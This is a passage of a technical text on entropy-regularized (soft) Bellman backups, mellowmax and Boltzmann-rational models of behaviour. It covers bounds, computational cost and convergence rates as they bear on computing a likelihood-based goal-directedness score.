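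The average can also magnify errors. At β = 1, action values of 2.4 and 0 average to 2.20, while 2.5 and −0.1 average to 2.32. Each action value changed by 0.1, but the average changed by 0.12. The change is still larger than 0.1 after multiplying by a discount factor of 0.98, so the update is not a contraction, meaning that it doesn't always bring two value functions closer together. This is harmless with a finite horizon, because one backward pass determines the values uniquely. With an infinite horizon, the backup may have several fixed points.

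For example, suppose an agent earns 0.2 for every step it stays in a job, and the process ends with no further reward when it quits. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.98. The value x of staying must satisfy x = 0.2 + 0.98 x e^x/(e^x + 1), which has solutions at 0.52, 2.99 and 9.98. Backups that start from zero converge to 0.52, where the agent stays with probability 0.63. Backups that start above 2.99 converge to 9.98, where it almost never quits. There are multiple solutions because a higher chance of staying later raises the value of staying now, which in turn raises the chance of staying. Ten steps of staying have a log-likelihood of −4.7 under the solution at 0.52 and almost 0 under the one at 9.98.

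Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, published the first known case of two solutions. Their MDP has two states, two actions and γ = 0.98, and both solutions exist over a range of β. At β = 16.55, some updates move the estimates away from the solutions. The estimates of SARSA, an algorithm that learns action values from experience, move back and forth between the two solutions and never converge. Among 200 random MDPs they generated, the averaging backup failed to converge within 1,000 iterations on 8 and had more than one solution on 3.

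Their replacement, mellowmax, is

mm_ω(x) = (1/ω) log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(ω x_i) ),

where n is the number of actions and ω plays the role of β. If no action value changes by more than δ, each exponential changes by a factor of at most e^(ωδ). So does their mean, and mellowmax therefore changes by at most δ. Discounting then makes the whole update a contraction. Mellowmax settled on all 200 random problems, in 201 iterations on average against 232 for the averaging backup.

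The same proof covers the log-sum-exp, which is mellowmax plus (log n)/ω. When every state has the same number of actions and every episode has the same length, this constant cancels from the action probabilities, so a softmax over mellowmax values in the corridor gives 0.650 again. Mellowmax has an advantage if episodes can end early, because a finished episode is worth 0 whether or not it is padded with dummy actions. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) derive a more general form in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, with a reference policy in place of the equal weights 1/n.

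Instead of that softmax, Asadi and Littman use the highest-entropy policy whose average action value equals the mellowmax value, which requires a different inverse temperature in each state. In the corridor at ω = 1, this policy's first step is to the right with probability 0.576. Readers therefore can't tell which likelihood a paper computes from a mention of mellowmax alone.

These defects may matter less for training agents than for computing a likelihood, which needs one set of probabilities for each β. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that the averaging backup improved the test scores of deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with neural networks. In *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator*, Gan, Zhang and Tan (2020) argue that mellowmax can smooth too much and propose a modified version.

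### How far soft values lie from optimal values

As β grows, the soft value approaches the optimal value V*. The soft value is the largest attainable sum of return and entropy bonus. An optimal policy already earns V*, and no policy can collect a bonus above log |A|/β per decision, so

0 ≤ V_soft(s) − V*(s) ≤ log |A| / (β(1 − γ)).

With T undiscounted decisions, T replaces 1/(1 − γ) in the bound. In the corridor, the gap is 0.744 at β = 1, against a bound of 1.386, and 0.004 at β = 5, against a bound of 0.277. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a corresponding bound for agents penalized for departing from a reference policy. Their values lie below the optimum instead of above it, and the maximum gap is the same when the reference policy is uniform.

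This bound gives no useful information about a score. For an optimal policy with γ = 1, the expected log-likelihood is −β times the value gap. Multiplying the bound by β therefore guarantees only a log-likelihood of at least −T log |A|, which random guessing achieves.

In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) prove a much sharper bound on the soft-optimal policy's return, excluding the bonus. Let Δ be the smallest loss from taking one suboptimal action and then acting optimally. For β of at least 1, the policy's return falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times β^c e^(−Δβ), where c is at most log |A|/(1 − γ) for a uniform reference policy. Their lower bound has the same exponential rate, up to powers of β. The proof assumes that every policy giving all actions positive probability visits every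 state.

The main step is that, as β increases, the log-probability log π_β(a|s) of a soft-optimal policy changes at a rate equal to the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is to take a once and then follow π_β than to follow π_β throughout. For a suboptimal action, this rate eventually settles at −Δ or lower, so the action's probability decays exponentially in β.

The exponential bound is tighter than the older 1/β bound on the same shortfall only when β is large. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and Δ = 1, the exponential bound is useless at β = 20, where the older bound is 0.35. At β = 50, the older bound is 0.14 and the exponential bound is less than 10⁻⁷.

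Müller and Cayci also bound the KL divergence of the limiting optimal policy from the soft-optimal one, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. If only one policy is optimal, this divergence is the discounted average negative log-likelihood of its actions under the soft-optimal policy. As β grows, the divergence shrinks at the same exponential rate, so a large finite β can approximate an infinite one when scoring an optimal system. If several policies are optimal, the soft policies approach the one with the highest discounted entropy, whereas the optimal-value softmax splits its probability evenly between tied actions.

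### Which calculation a paper means

MEG and *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) both use the soft backup. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies it to language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Pitis calls it "Boltzmann rationality".

Other papers use the same name for the optimal-value softmax. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls this one of the most common models of behaviour and cites Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 work as an example. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "Boltzmann-rational" for the optimal-value softmax and "causal entropy maximisation" for the soft backup. Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis on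 Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior*, also use a softmax over Q*, so their β is not the one that MEG fits. They describe β as controlling goal-directedness and use negative values for "goal-averse" behaviour. In *Human irrationality* (2021), "Boltzmann-rationality" means replacing the maximum in the Bellman update with a Boltzmann operator, as the averaging backup does.

Confusing these models can lead an analyst to infer the wrong reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an analyst who assumes the optimal-value softmax can have the wrong β and still recover a reward that ranks policies correctly. This guarantee does not hold for any other error in the model of behaviour, including using the wrong backup.

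The meaning of β also needs checking. In *Beyond Imitation* and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* it is the temperature, so larger values mean more random behaviour. Nachum and colleagues proved that only the soft-optimal policy and its values satisfy π(a|s) = exp(β (r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s))) for every state and action. Readers can use this equation to check for soft optimality when a paper gives values and probabilities but no clear formula.

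## What does a backup cost in states and actions?

Most of the computation in a soft Bellman backup is averaging W over next states. With S states and A actions, the backup does this for each of the SA state-action pairs, multiplying each transition probability by the W of the state it leads to. This takes S²A multiplications with a dense table, which stores a probability for every next state, even when it is zero. A sparse table stores only the successors that can occur, which reduces the count to SAb if each pair has b successors. With either table, the backup also computes SA exponentials and S logarithms.

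A sweep is one pass through all the states. A task with horizon T requires T sweeps, and an infinite-horizon task requires repeated sweeps until the values converge.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. Wind sometimes pushes the agent up one extra square, so a move has at most two outcomes. The table compares a grid of this size with a 100 by 100 grid, assuming four actions and two successors in both.

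| | 4 × 10 grid | 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|
| States | 40 | 10,000 |
| Multiplications per sweep, dense | 6,400 | 400 million |
| Multiplications per sweep, sparse | 320 | 80,000 |
| Exponentials per sweep | 160 | 40,000 |
| Dense table, double precision | 51 kB | 3.2 GB |
| Sparse table | about 4.5 kB | about 1.1 MB |

The sparse form reduces the work by a factor of S/b, which is 20 on the small grid and 5,000 on the large one. Either form is fast enough on the small grid, but on the large one the dense form spends nearly all its time multiplying by zero. Once the table is sparse, the exponentials may take longer than the multiplications, because each exponential takes several times as long as a multiplication.

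A stationary policy takes SA numbers to store, or 320 kB on the large grid. A time-dependent policy takes TSA numbers, or 320 MB for a thousand steps. With four actions, storing only W takes a quarter of that space, and the action probabilities at any step can be recomputed from the next step's W.

### What a score needs beyond the backup

For a known reward with γ = 1, the log-likelihood at a given β requires only W at the start and the expected return of the policy being scored, which has to be computed once. To improve β, MacDermott and colleagues adjust it by the difference between the system's expected return and the model agent's, so each β step also requires the model agent's expected return.

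One way to compute the expected return is a forward pass. We start with the probability of each starting state, then apply the model policy and the transitions one step at a time. In the corridor at β = 1, the first move puts probability 0.650 on cell 2 and 0.350 on cell 1. From cell 2 the agent steps right with probability 0.731, so the expected return is 0.650 × 0.731 = 0.475. The forward pass needs about as many multiplications as the backward one, but it uses the policy in the opposite order, so we must store the policy or W for every time step.

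The alternative is to carry the expected return J backwards alongside W:

J_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) ( r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) J_{t+1}(s') ).

This also gives 0.475 and needs memory for only two time steps. J is the derivative of W with respect to β, so we can check the code by comparing J with the slope of W. At β = 1, the slope of log(e^β + 3) is e/(e + 3) = 0.475. The same method works for the log-likelihood when γ is below 1 and the shortcut fails. We replace the reward with the model policy's log-probability, average over the actions of the policy being scored, and leave the sum undiscounted.

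When the reward is unknown, the forward pass is usually better. If the reward has n adjustable parameters, the backward pass would need n extra quantities, one for each derivative. The forward pass computes the occupancy of every state once, and the same occupancies can be used for all the parameters. MacDermott and colleagues represent the unknown reward with a neural network that has 256 hidden units, so the saving in computation is large.

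The total computation is the computation in these two passes times the number of β steps. On the 4 by 10 grid with 50 decisions and 100 β steps, this takes 3.2 million multiplications with a sparse table and 64 million with a dense one. Compiled code on a laptop can do either in well under a second. When the reward is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues update β and the reward in the same loop, so the computation in the two passes is multiplied by the number of iterations. Refitting β from scratch after every reward step would multiply it by the number of β steps times the number of reward steps.

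### Measured times

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, timed soft value iteration while fitting rewards to demonstrations. They used an Intel Xeon E5-2690 v4 processor and no graphics card, because their code ran faster without one. Their test problems included Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects, and Mountain Car, a driving task whose positions and speeds they divided into 100 intervals each.

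| | Objectworld, 64 × 64 | Mountain Car, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving for the soft values | 2.91 s | 105.75 s |
| Occupancy of the model policy | 2.13 s | 9.07 s |
| Whole reward step | 5.14 s | 114.86 s |
| Whole fit | 10,699 s | 4,196 s |

The Objectworld fit took almost three hours, or about 2,000 reward steps at 5.14 seconds each. A 16 by 16 version took 32 seconds. Having 16 times as many states made the fit take 332 times as long, which is closer to the factor of 256 expected with dense arithmetic than to the factor of 16 expected with sparse arithmetic. An agent in Objectworld can reach only neighbouring squares, so a sparse implementation would probably have been much faster. Mountain Car's transitions are harder to make sparse because Sanghvi and colleagues estimated them by smoothing recorded data, which gives many next states a small probability.

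They mainly studied two shortcuts from economics that avoid solving for the soft values at every reward step. The conditional choice probability (CCP) method estimates the demonstrator's policy directly from the data and computes the soft values of continuing to follow it. For a fixed policy these values are linear in the reward, so after one slow preparatory computation, each reward step is a matrix multiplication. The nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL) method repeats this process a few times, each time starting from the policy it has just fitted. The time for a reward step fell from 114.86 to 1.84 seconds on Mountain Car, and the time for the whole Objectworld fit fell to 341 seconds with NPL and 104 with CCP.

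In exchange, the model policy is no longer guaranteed to be soft-optimal. NPL reaches the exact answer if its first policy estimate is close enough to the soft-optimal policy, which it may not be when there are few demonstrations. When Sanghvi and colleagues withheld the demonstrator's policy for half of a grid, NPL failed to recover the reward, while the exact method did well. The assumption also suits MEG poorly, because MEG has to score systems that may be far from soft-optimal for the reward in question. The preparation also stores a table of how often each state follows each state-action pair. This table has S²A entries, most of them nonzero even when the transitions are sparse.

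Parallel hardware helps with large problems because each state's update within a sweep is independent of the others. *Inside madupite* (Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that splits the states of a sparse MDP among many processors. With γ = 0.99, it solved a maze of about a million states and five actions in under 1.6 minutes on 32 cores of a computing cluster. A dense transition table for that maze would take 40 terabytes.

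Madupite minimises costs with ordinary backups, so this time is only a guide to what a soft version would need. A soft version would average over next states in the same way. But madupite alternates between choosing the best action in each state and evaluating the resulting policy, which has b successors per state. A soft policy uses every action, so it can have up to Ab successors per state, and each evaluation would take more computation.

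Adding processors also brings diminishing returns. Gargiani and colleagues estimate that 95% of their code can run in parallel, which limits the speedup to a factor of 20 on any number of cores. On a laptop, a problem with 1,000 states and 500 actions took 1.21 seconds on one core and 0.88 on four. For small MDPs like those in the MEG experiments, running several values of β in parallel makes more sense, since their backups are independent and can share one transition table.

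### Every binary feature doubles the states

Suppose the 100 by 100 grid contains doors that can be open or closed. The state must record whether each door is open, so every door doubles S. This doubles the computation for a sparse sweep and quadruples it for a dense one. With ten doors there are 10 million states, which is still manageable. With twenty there are 10.5 billion, and storing W alone takes 84 GB.

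Monfort (2017), in *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control*, faced this problem when predicting the order in which people draw the strokes of a letter. The state records the pen's last two positions and which line segments are already drawn. A letter K with 16 points and 15 segments has 2¹⁵ × 17² states, or about 9.47 million, and one more segment would double that. A single sweep is feasible, but Monfort went through a training set of 400 drawings ten times.

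A large action set can require just as much computation. Monfort's second task was to predict what footballers do with the ball. There are 1,433 possible actions, and the state consists of the last two actions. This gives 2.05 million states but 2.9 billion state-action pairs, and every sweep computes an exponential for each pair.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that computing MEG may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. The exact calculation requires listing the states, and each added feature multiplies their number, so a faster computer can handle only a few more features.

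### Backing up only some of the states

If we know where the agent starts, we can leave out the states it can't reach in the time available and lose no accuracy. From a corner of a windless 100 by 100 grid, an agent can reach at most 231 of the 10,000 cells in 20 steps.

To reduce the computation further, we have to leave out states that the agent could reach but probably won't. Monfort's heuristic-guided softened value iteration starts with an upper bound on every state's soft value. It then simulates a run of the current model policy, backs up the states along that run from last to first, and repeats until the values settle. The method never backs up unlikely states, so they keep their initial bounds. Monfort notes that the method has no guaranteed limit on its error or running time.

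The corridor shows how much error a guess can cause. Suppose β = 1 and we never back up cell 1 for the last decision. The reward there is at most 1, so an optimistic guess for W is 1 + log 2 = 1.693, but the true value is 0.693. Using the guess raises W at the start from 1.744 to 2.214. It lowers the log-likelihood of stepping right twice from −0.744 to −1.214 and the score from 0.643 to 0.172.

The direction of the error is predictable because raising any successor's W can only raise W at the start. Optimistic guesses therefore make the likelihood of the whole run too low, and repeating the calculation with pessimistic guesses gives an upper bound. In this example, the pessimistic guess for cell 1 is log 2, which happens to be exact.

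Monfort's second algorithm, SoftStar, restores a bound by tracking the path weight it leaves out. It adapts A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths with a heuristic. SoftStar expands states outwards from the start, starting with those that seem to carry the most path weight, and then runs soft backups over the expanded states only. The total optimistic weight of the unexpanded states at the edge of the search is an upper bound on the missing weight. Monfort proves that, with a suitable heuristic, the search can reach any desired accuracy.

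The proof doesn't guarantee a fast search. On a random problem with 20,000 states, an exact matrix calculation took over 10 minutes. SoftStar took about a second when its heuristic was at least 75% of the true value, but over 26 minutes with no heuristic. On the handwriting task, training took about 5 hours with SoftStar and 9 hours with the simulated runs.

A soft backup has to count every path, including those an ordinary shortest-path search would discard after finding a better one, because the worse paths together may carry much of the probability. Restricting the backup to a subset of states therefore works best when β is large and the agent is predictable. At β = 0 every action sequence has the same weight, so no small set of states is enough. An evaluator fitting β to a mediocre system will need the likelihood at low β, where restriction saves the least computation.

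### Sampling instead of listing

Sampling removes the dependence on S by averaging W over a few next states drawn from a simulator instead of over all successors. But the log-sum-exp is convex, so random errors in its inputs make its output too large on average. In the icy corridor, if we draw one next state for the first step to the right, we get W = 1.744 when the step succeeds and 1.386 when it fails. The expected value is 1.672, slightly above the exact 1.665. Such errors can accumulate over many decisions, and if we draw more samples at every step to reduce them, the number of simulator calls grows exponentially with depth.

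*Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2026) reduces this growth with an algorithm called SmoothCruiser. The algorithm first roughly estimates each action's value and replaces the log-sum-exp with a straight-line approximation around those estimates. It then draws one action from the corresponding softmax and estimates only that action's value more precisely. Because the log-sum-exp is smooth, the error of the straight line is proportional to the square of the rough estimates' error, so rough estimates accurate to about √ε are enough for a final accuracy of ε. The number of simulator calls grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, regardless of the number of states.

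This guarantee is weaker than that of an exact backup. It holds with high probability rather than certainty, only for discounted problems, and for one state at a time, so scoring a run means repeating the calculation at every state visited. The guarantee also weakens as β grows, because the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum, which has a sharp corner where actions tie. The constants are so large that with four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, the first averaging step alone needs more than 10 billion samples per action. Grill and colleagues consider the algorithm impractical in most situations.

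When the reward is unknown, a search over rewards may miss the best one, so the search gives only a lower bound on the MEG score, even with exact backups. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this bound becomes approximate when soft values and returns are sampled, since sampling error can push the result above the true score.

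## When do repeated backups converge, and how many are needed?

Starting from W = 0, k sweeps give the exact soft values for an agent with k decisions left. A task with horizon T therefore needs only T sweeps, whether or not the values would converge. If the task has no last decision, the sweeps must continue until the k-decision cutoff is too far away to affect the agent's choices. The number of sweeps this takes depends on γ, β and the layout of the MDP.

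### A fixed horizon

With a fixed horizon, a likelihood must use the action probabilities for the number of decisions left at each step. In the corridor at β = 1 and γ = 1, the probability of stepping right from cell 1 rises from 0.650 with two decisions left to 0.679 with three. Far from the end, the probability levels off at 0.720 in cell 1 and 0.891 in cell 2. Using these two limits for the walker who has two decisions and steps right twice would give a log-likelihood of −0.444 instead of −0.744, and a score of 0.943 instead of 0.643.

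With fifteen or more decisions left, the corridor's probabilities are within about 10⁻⁶ of their limits. An implementation for a long task, such as one with T = 1,000, could therefore store one policy for the early decisions and separate policies for only the last fifteen.

The values themselves never converge when γ = 1. Every sweep multiplies the vector of exp(W) values by the same matrix, so each sweep eventually scales the vector by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 3.572 here. This adds log 3.572, or about 1.273, to W in every cell.

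### Why discounting guarantees convergence

When γ is below 1, the values converge from any starting point and at every β. The proof uses the fact that if every exponent in a log-sum-exp changes by an amount between two limits, the result changes by an amount between the same limits. Mellowmax also has this property.

If two value functions differ by at most D in every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most D. A backup uses the same rewards for both, so the exponents differ by at most γD. The new values are the log-sum-exps of these exponents, so they also differ by at most γD, which makes the backup a contraction.

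A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated backups converge to it. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Kang gives this proof for action values. The argument also covers zero and negative β, because β enters only through the reward term, which cancels. Reducing the error tenfold takes at most 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99.

An analyst can't observe the distance to the fixed point but can bound it using how much the last sweep changed the values. If no value changed by more than D, the next sweep changes each value by at most γD, the one after by at most γ²D, and so on, so the remaining changes total at most γD/(1 − γ). *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) states this bound for a fixed policy, and the same geometric series applies to soft backups. At γ = 0.99, the remaining error can be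 99 times the last change, so if code stops when the values change by less than 10⁻⁶, they may still be off by nearly 10⁻⁴.

### From value errors to likelihood errors

Computing the likelihood requires accurate log-probabilities. Each log-probability is an action's exponent minus the log-sum-exp of all the exponents in that state. If every exponent is wrong by at most η, so is the log-sum-exp, and the log-probability is therefore wrong by at most 2η. The exponents are βQ, so an error of at most ε in Q changes a log-probability by at most 2|β|ε. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses the same inequality to show that the policy converges when Q does.

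Accurate values don't guarantee an accurate policy when β is large, because the softmax multiplies the values by β. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that soft and optimal action values differ by an amount of order 1/β, so the difference may not vanish after multiplying by β. The soft backup and the optimal-value softmax can therefore divide probability differently among tied actions even as β goes to infinity.

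We can now count sweeps in the worst case. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, let β be positive, and start from W = 0. The exact W is at most (β + log |A|)/(1 − γ), so the log-probabilities computed in sweep k are wrong by at most

2 γ^k (β + log |A|)/(1 − γ).

The third column of the table gives the number of sweeps that brings this below 10⁻⁶ with four actions.

| γ | β | Sweeps from the bound above | Sweeps after ignoring constants |
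|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | about 170 | about 150 |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 1,990 | about 1,830 |
| 0.99 | 10 | about 2,140 | about 2,060 |
| 0.999 | 1 | about 22,300 | about 20,700 |

The number of backups needed depends much more on the discount factor γ than on β. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by almost twelve, whereas multiplying β by ten adds about 8%, because β appears only inside a logarithm.

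The last column uses the fact that adding a constant to every W doesn't change the action probabilities. Starting from zero therefore gives the same policies as starting from the middle of the range in which W must lie, which is only β/(1 − γ) wide. This reduces the bound on the log-probability error to γ^k β/(1 − γ), which doesn't depend on the number of actions. At β = 0 the bound is correctly zero, since the policy is uniform from the first sweep.

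The tolerance applies to each decision, so a run of 1,000 decisions could accumulate an error of 0.001 nats. An analyst who tries many settings of β can start each calculation from the values computed for the previous β. The bound then depends on the change in β instead of β itself. At γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 reduces the worst case from about 1,830 sweeps to 1,375.

### Why the probabilities settle before the values

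These counts are often far higher than necessary. In the corridor at γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the values take about 155 sweeps to come within 10⁻⁶ of their limits, but the action probabilities take about 15.

The slope of a log-sum-exp with respect to each exponent is that action's softmax probability. Near the solution, one backup therefore multiplies the vector of errors by γP, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the model policy. P leaves an error that is the same in every state unchanged, so that error shrinks only by a factor of γ per backup, but it has no effect on the policy. Errors that differ between states also shrink because the agent's movement averages them out. In the long run, each backup multiplies them by γλ, where λ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of P. In the corridor, λ is 0.40, so each sweep multiplies the differences between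 cells by 0.36 and the error shared by all cells by 0.9.

Economists call this strong convergence. Morton and Wecker described it in 1977, but their proof treated the policy as already optimal, although it keeps changing from sweep to sweep. Bray found this gap and gave a new proof in *Strong convergence and dynamic economic models* (2019) for the case where P is ergodic, meaning that the distribution of the agent's position eventually no longer depends on where it started. Payoffs after that point add the same amount to every state's value, so they don't affect the differences.

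Bray models a supermarket manager who orders stock every day, with a daily discount factor of 0.9997. Reducing the error in the values a thousandfold takes about 23,000 sweeps, equivalent to looking 63 years ahead. For the median product, λ is 0.9775, and reducing the error in the differences a thousandfold takes about 300 sweeps, equivalent to ten months. For a tenth of the 246 products, λ is at least 0.9973, so the differences need about 2,300 sweeps or more.

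An earlier draft, *Strong Convergence and the Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (Bray, 2017), applies the idea to a version of Rust's bus-engine problem, which uses the soft backup. The replacement probabilities settle within 32 sweeps, but the values need more than 100,000 when the discount factor is 0.9999. Between sweeps 32 and 64, the expected cost of running a new engine rises from 88.42 to 179.74, while the difference between that cost and the cost of running an engine with 100,000 miles changes only from 7.02 to 7.01. Bray found the shortcut through a bug that made the code stop when the policy settled. Fixing the bug made the program much slower and left the estimates unchanged. In the draft's simulations, stopping early cut the estimation time from 458 processor hours to 21.

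*On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs* (Mustafin and Olshevsky, 2024) extends the result, proving that ordinary value iteration can converge faster than the rate γ if the optimal policy is unique and its transition matrix is ergodic. *Leveraging Uniformization and Sparsity for Estimation and Computation* (2024) extends Bray's rate to continuous-time games. The soft backup meets Mustafin and Olshevsky's conditions more easily than the ordinary one. Its optimal policy is always unique, and at any finite β that policy gives every action positive probability, so it can reach every state that a random walk can reach.

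#### What β does to the rate

The inverse temperature does not affect the worst-case factor γ, but it determines P and therefore λ. Suppose there are two rooms, and in each the agent can stay or cross to the other. Staying earns 1 in the better room and 0.995 in the worse one, and crossing earns 0. With γ = 0.99, a perfect optimiser in the worse room would always stay. The table gives the number of backups needed for an accuracy of 10⁻⁶.

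| | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in the worse room | 0.729 | 0.996 |
| λ | 0.461 | 0.996 |
| Factor by which the error in the difference shrinks | 0.457 | 0.986 |
| Sweeps until the probabilities settle | about 12 | about 1,100 |
| Sweeps until the values settle | about 1,860 | about 2,060 |

At β = 1 the agent crosses between rooms often, so its starting room soon has little effect on where it is. At β = 10 it almost never crosses, so the value of starting in the better room depends on payoffs far in the future. A larger β doesn't always have this effect. In the corridor it sends the walker to cell 3 from every cell, and λ goes to zero.

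If the backups stop before the policy converges, the error in the likelihood also depends on which actions the scored system takes. After 100 sweeps at β = 10, the log-probability of crossing from the worse room is still about 1.4 nats too low, but the log-probability of staying is only 0.003 nats too high. The likelihood would be almost right for a system that always stays, but each crossing would add about 1.4 nats of error.

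#### A stopping rule for probabilities

Bray takes advantage of this by using relative value iteration, which subtracts the value of one reference state from all the others after each sweep. The algorithm stops when no difference changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). Bray cites a guarantee that the resulting policy earns within ε of the optimal value.

A likelihood needs a guarantee about log-probabilities, and the contraction argument provides one. Suppose the last sweep raised every W by at least m and at most M. The next sweep raises every W by between γm and γM, and so on, so the errors in the exponents lie between γm/(1 − γ) and γM/(1 − γ). The part they have in common cancels, so the log-probabilities computed in that sweep are wrong by at most

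γ(M − m)/(1 − γ).

Applied to W, Bray's threshold therefore also keeps the error in every log-probability below ε.

In the corridor at γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the tenth sweep still raises W by 0.49 in every cell, so the values may be off by as much as 4.4, and the actual error is that large. But the increases in the three cells differ by less than 0.0001, so every log-probability is within 0.001 of its limit.

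The discounted log-likelihood can be computed as β times the discounted return, minus W at the start state. This shortcut depends on the level of W, so an analyst who stops once the differences in W between states have settled needs to add up log-probabilities instead. In the corridor after ten sweeps, the shortcut would be wrong by more than 4 nats.

### No discounting and no deadline

With γ = 1 and no horizon, the contraction proof no longer shows that the error shrinks with each backup. In the corridor, W grows forever, but it grows by the same amount in every state, so the policy still converges. In a task that can end, growth that differs between states can leave the agent without a sensible policy.

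Take a state with four actions. Three loop back to the same state at a cost of c, and the fourth exits for free and ends the episode with value 0. The soft Bellman equation is

e^W = 1 + 3 e^(−βc) e^W,

so e^W = 1/(1 − 3e^(−βc)). This is positive and finite only if 3e^(−βc) is below 1, which requires β > (log 3)/c.

The threshold comes from counting paths. There are 3^n ways to loop n times before leaving, each with weight e^(−βcn). If each extra loop reduces a path's weight by less than a factor of three, the total weight of the paths with n loops grows with n, and the sum diverges. Equivalently, the choice among three loops adds an entropy bonus of up to (log 3)/β, and when that exceeds c, the agent prefers to loop forever.

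The table gives the solution for c = 1, where the threshold is 1.099.

| β | W | Probability of exiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no finite solution | tends to 0 as backups continue |
| 1.2 | 2.339 | 0.096 |
| log 4 ≈ 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.980 |

Each backup multiplies the error in e^W by 3e^(−β), which is 0.41 at β = 2 and 0.90 at β = 1.2, so convergence slows near the threshold.

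The third row poses a problem for a goal-directedness score. A system that chooses uniformly among the four actions exits with probability 1/4, and the β that fits it is 1.386. Normally β = 0 represents random choice, but here the soft Bellman equation has no solution when β is zero or negative. The score can still be computed, but β no longer measures how strongly the system favours better actions.

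For deterministic transitions, the general condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exp(βr) weights between non-terminal states is below 1. For example, if every step in the corridor has reward −c and the episode ends in cell 3, the largest eigenvalue is e^(−βc) times the golden ratio, 1.618, so a solution exists only if β exceeds 0.481/c.

Replacing the bonus with a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence of the agent's policy from a reference policy removes most of the problem. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) studies this penalty in tasks with γ = 1 that end at a goal. It sketches a proof that soft value iteration and soft policy iteration both converge under conditions taken from shortest-path theory, provided the optimal value is bounded above and the algorithms start from a proper policy, one that reaches the goal in finite expected time from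 every state.

With a uniform reference policy, the penalty equals the usual entropy bonus up to a constant of (log |A|)/β per decision, which matters when episodes vary in length. In the looping state, the constant changes the equation to e^W = 1/4 + (3/4) e^(−βc) e^W, which has a solution at every β above −0.288/c. At β = 0 the solution is W = 0, and the policy is uniform. This is the mellowmax backup again, and it suits open-ended tasks better than the plain log-sum-exp if β = 0 should mean random choice.

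#### An action that amplifies the future

Pitis found a related threshold in a problem where one action has a discount factor above 1, as an investment might. The problem has one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and the risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. Always taking the safe action is optimal and has value 20.

Dividing the soft Bellman equation by exp(βV) gives

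1 = exp(β(10 − V/2)) + exp(β(V − 25)).

If x and y are the two terms on the right, then x²y = exp(−5β) for every V. Under this constraint, x + y is at least 3(exp(−5β)/4)^(1/3), with equality at x = 2y. The equation has a solution only if this minimum is at most 1, which requires β to be at least (1/5) log(27/4), or about 0.382. For smaller β, the risky action always remains probable enough for its doubling to increase the value without limit.

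Above the threshold there are two solutions. At β = 1 they are V = 20.01, where the agent almost always plays safe, and V = 24.91, where it takes the risk with probability 0.91. Backups that start below 24.91 converge to the first solution, and those that start above it diverge. Under ordinary discounting, a large starting guess would not prevent convergence.

Pitis also gives a condition under which the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution at every positive β, so there is no threshold. For every fixed policy, the matrix of transition probabilities weighted by the discount factors must have all its eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value. In Pitis's earlier work, this condition follows, with a technical assumption, from an axiom that the far future eventually stops mattering under any policy. The condition fails for the policy that always takes the risk, whose matrix has an eigenvalue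 of 2, and for the policy that loops forever in the four-action example, whose matrix has an eigenvalue of 1. Both examples still have solutions at large β, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. An analyst can check the condition once and then vary β freely.

### Soft policy iteration

When γ is close to 1 and the differences settle slowly, soft policy iteration needs far fewer steps. A soft backup uses each new policy for only one decision before updating again. Soft policy iteration works out the value of following the policy forever:

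1. Compute the softmax policy π from the current W.
2. Solve the linear system (I − γP)W = βr + H for the new W, where P is the transition matrix under π, and r and H are π's expected reward and entropy in each state.
3. Repeat until the policy stops changing.

This is Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing the function with a straight-line approximation at the current guess and solving that instead. Write T(W) for one soft backup, so that the equation to solve is W = T(W). The slope of T at W is γP. The backup itself equals βr + H + γPW, because the softmax policy attains the maximum of reward plus entropy. The straight-line approximation at a new point W′ is therefore

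T(W) + γP(W′ − W) = βr + H + γPW′.

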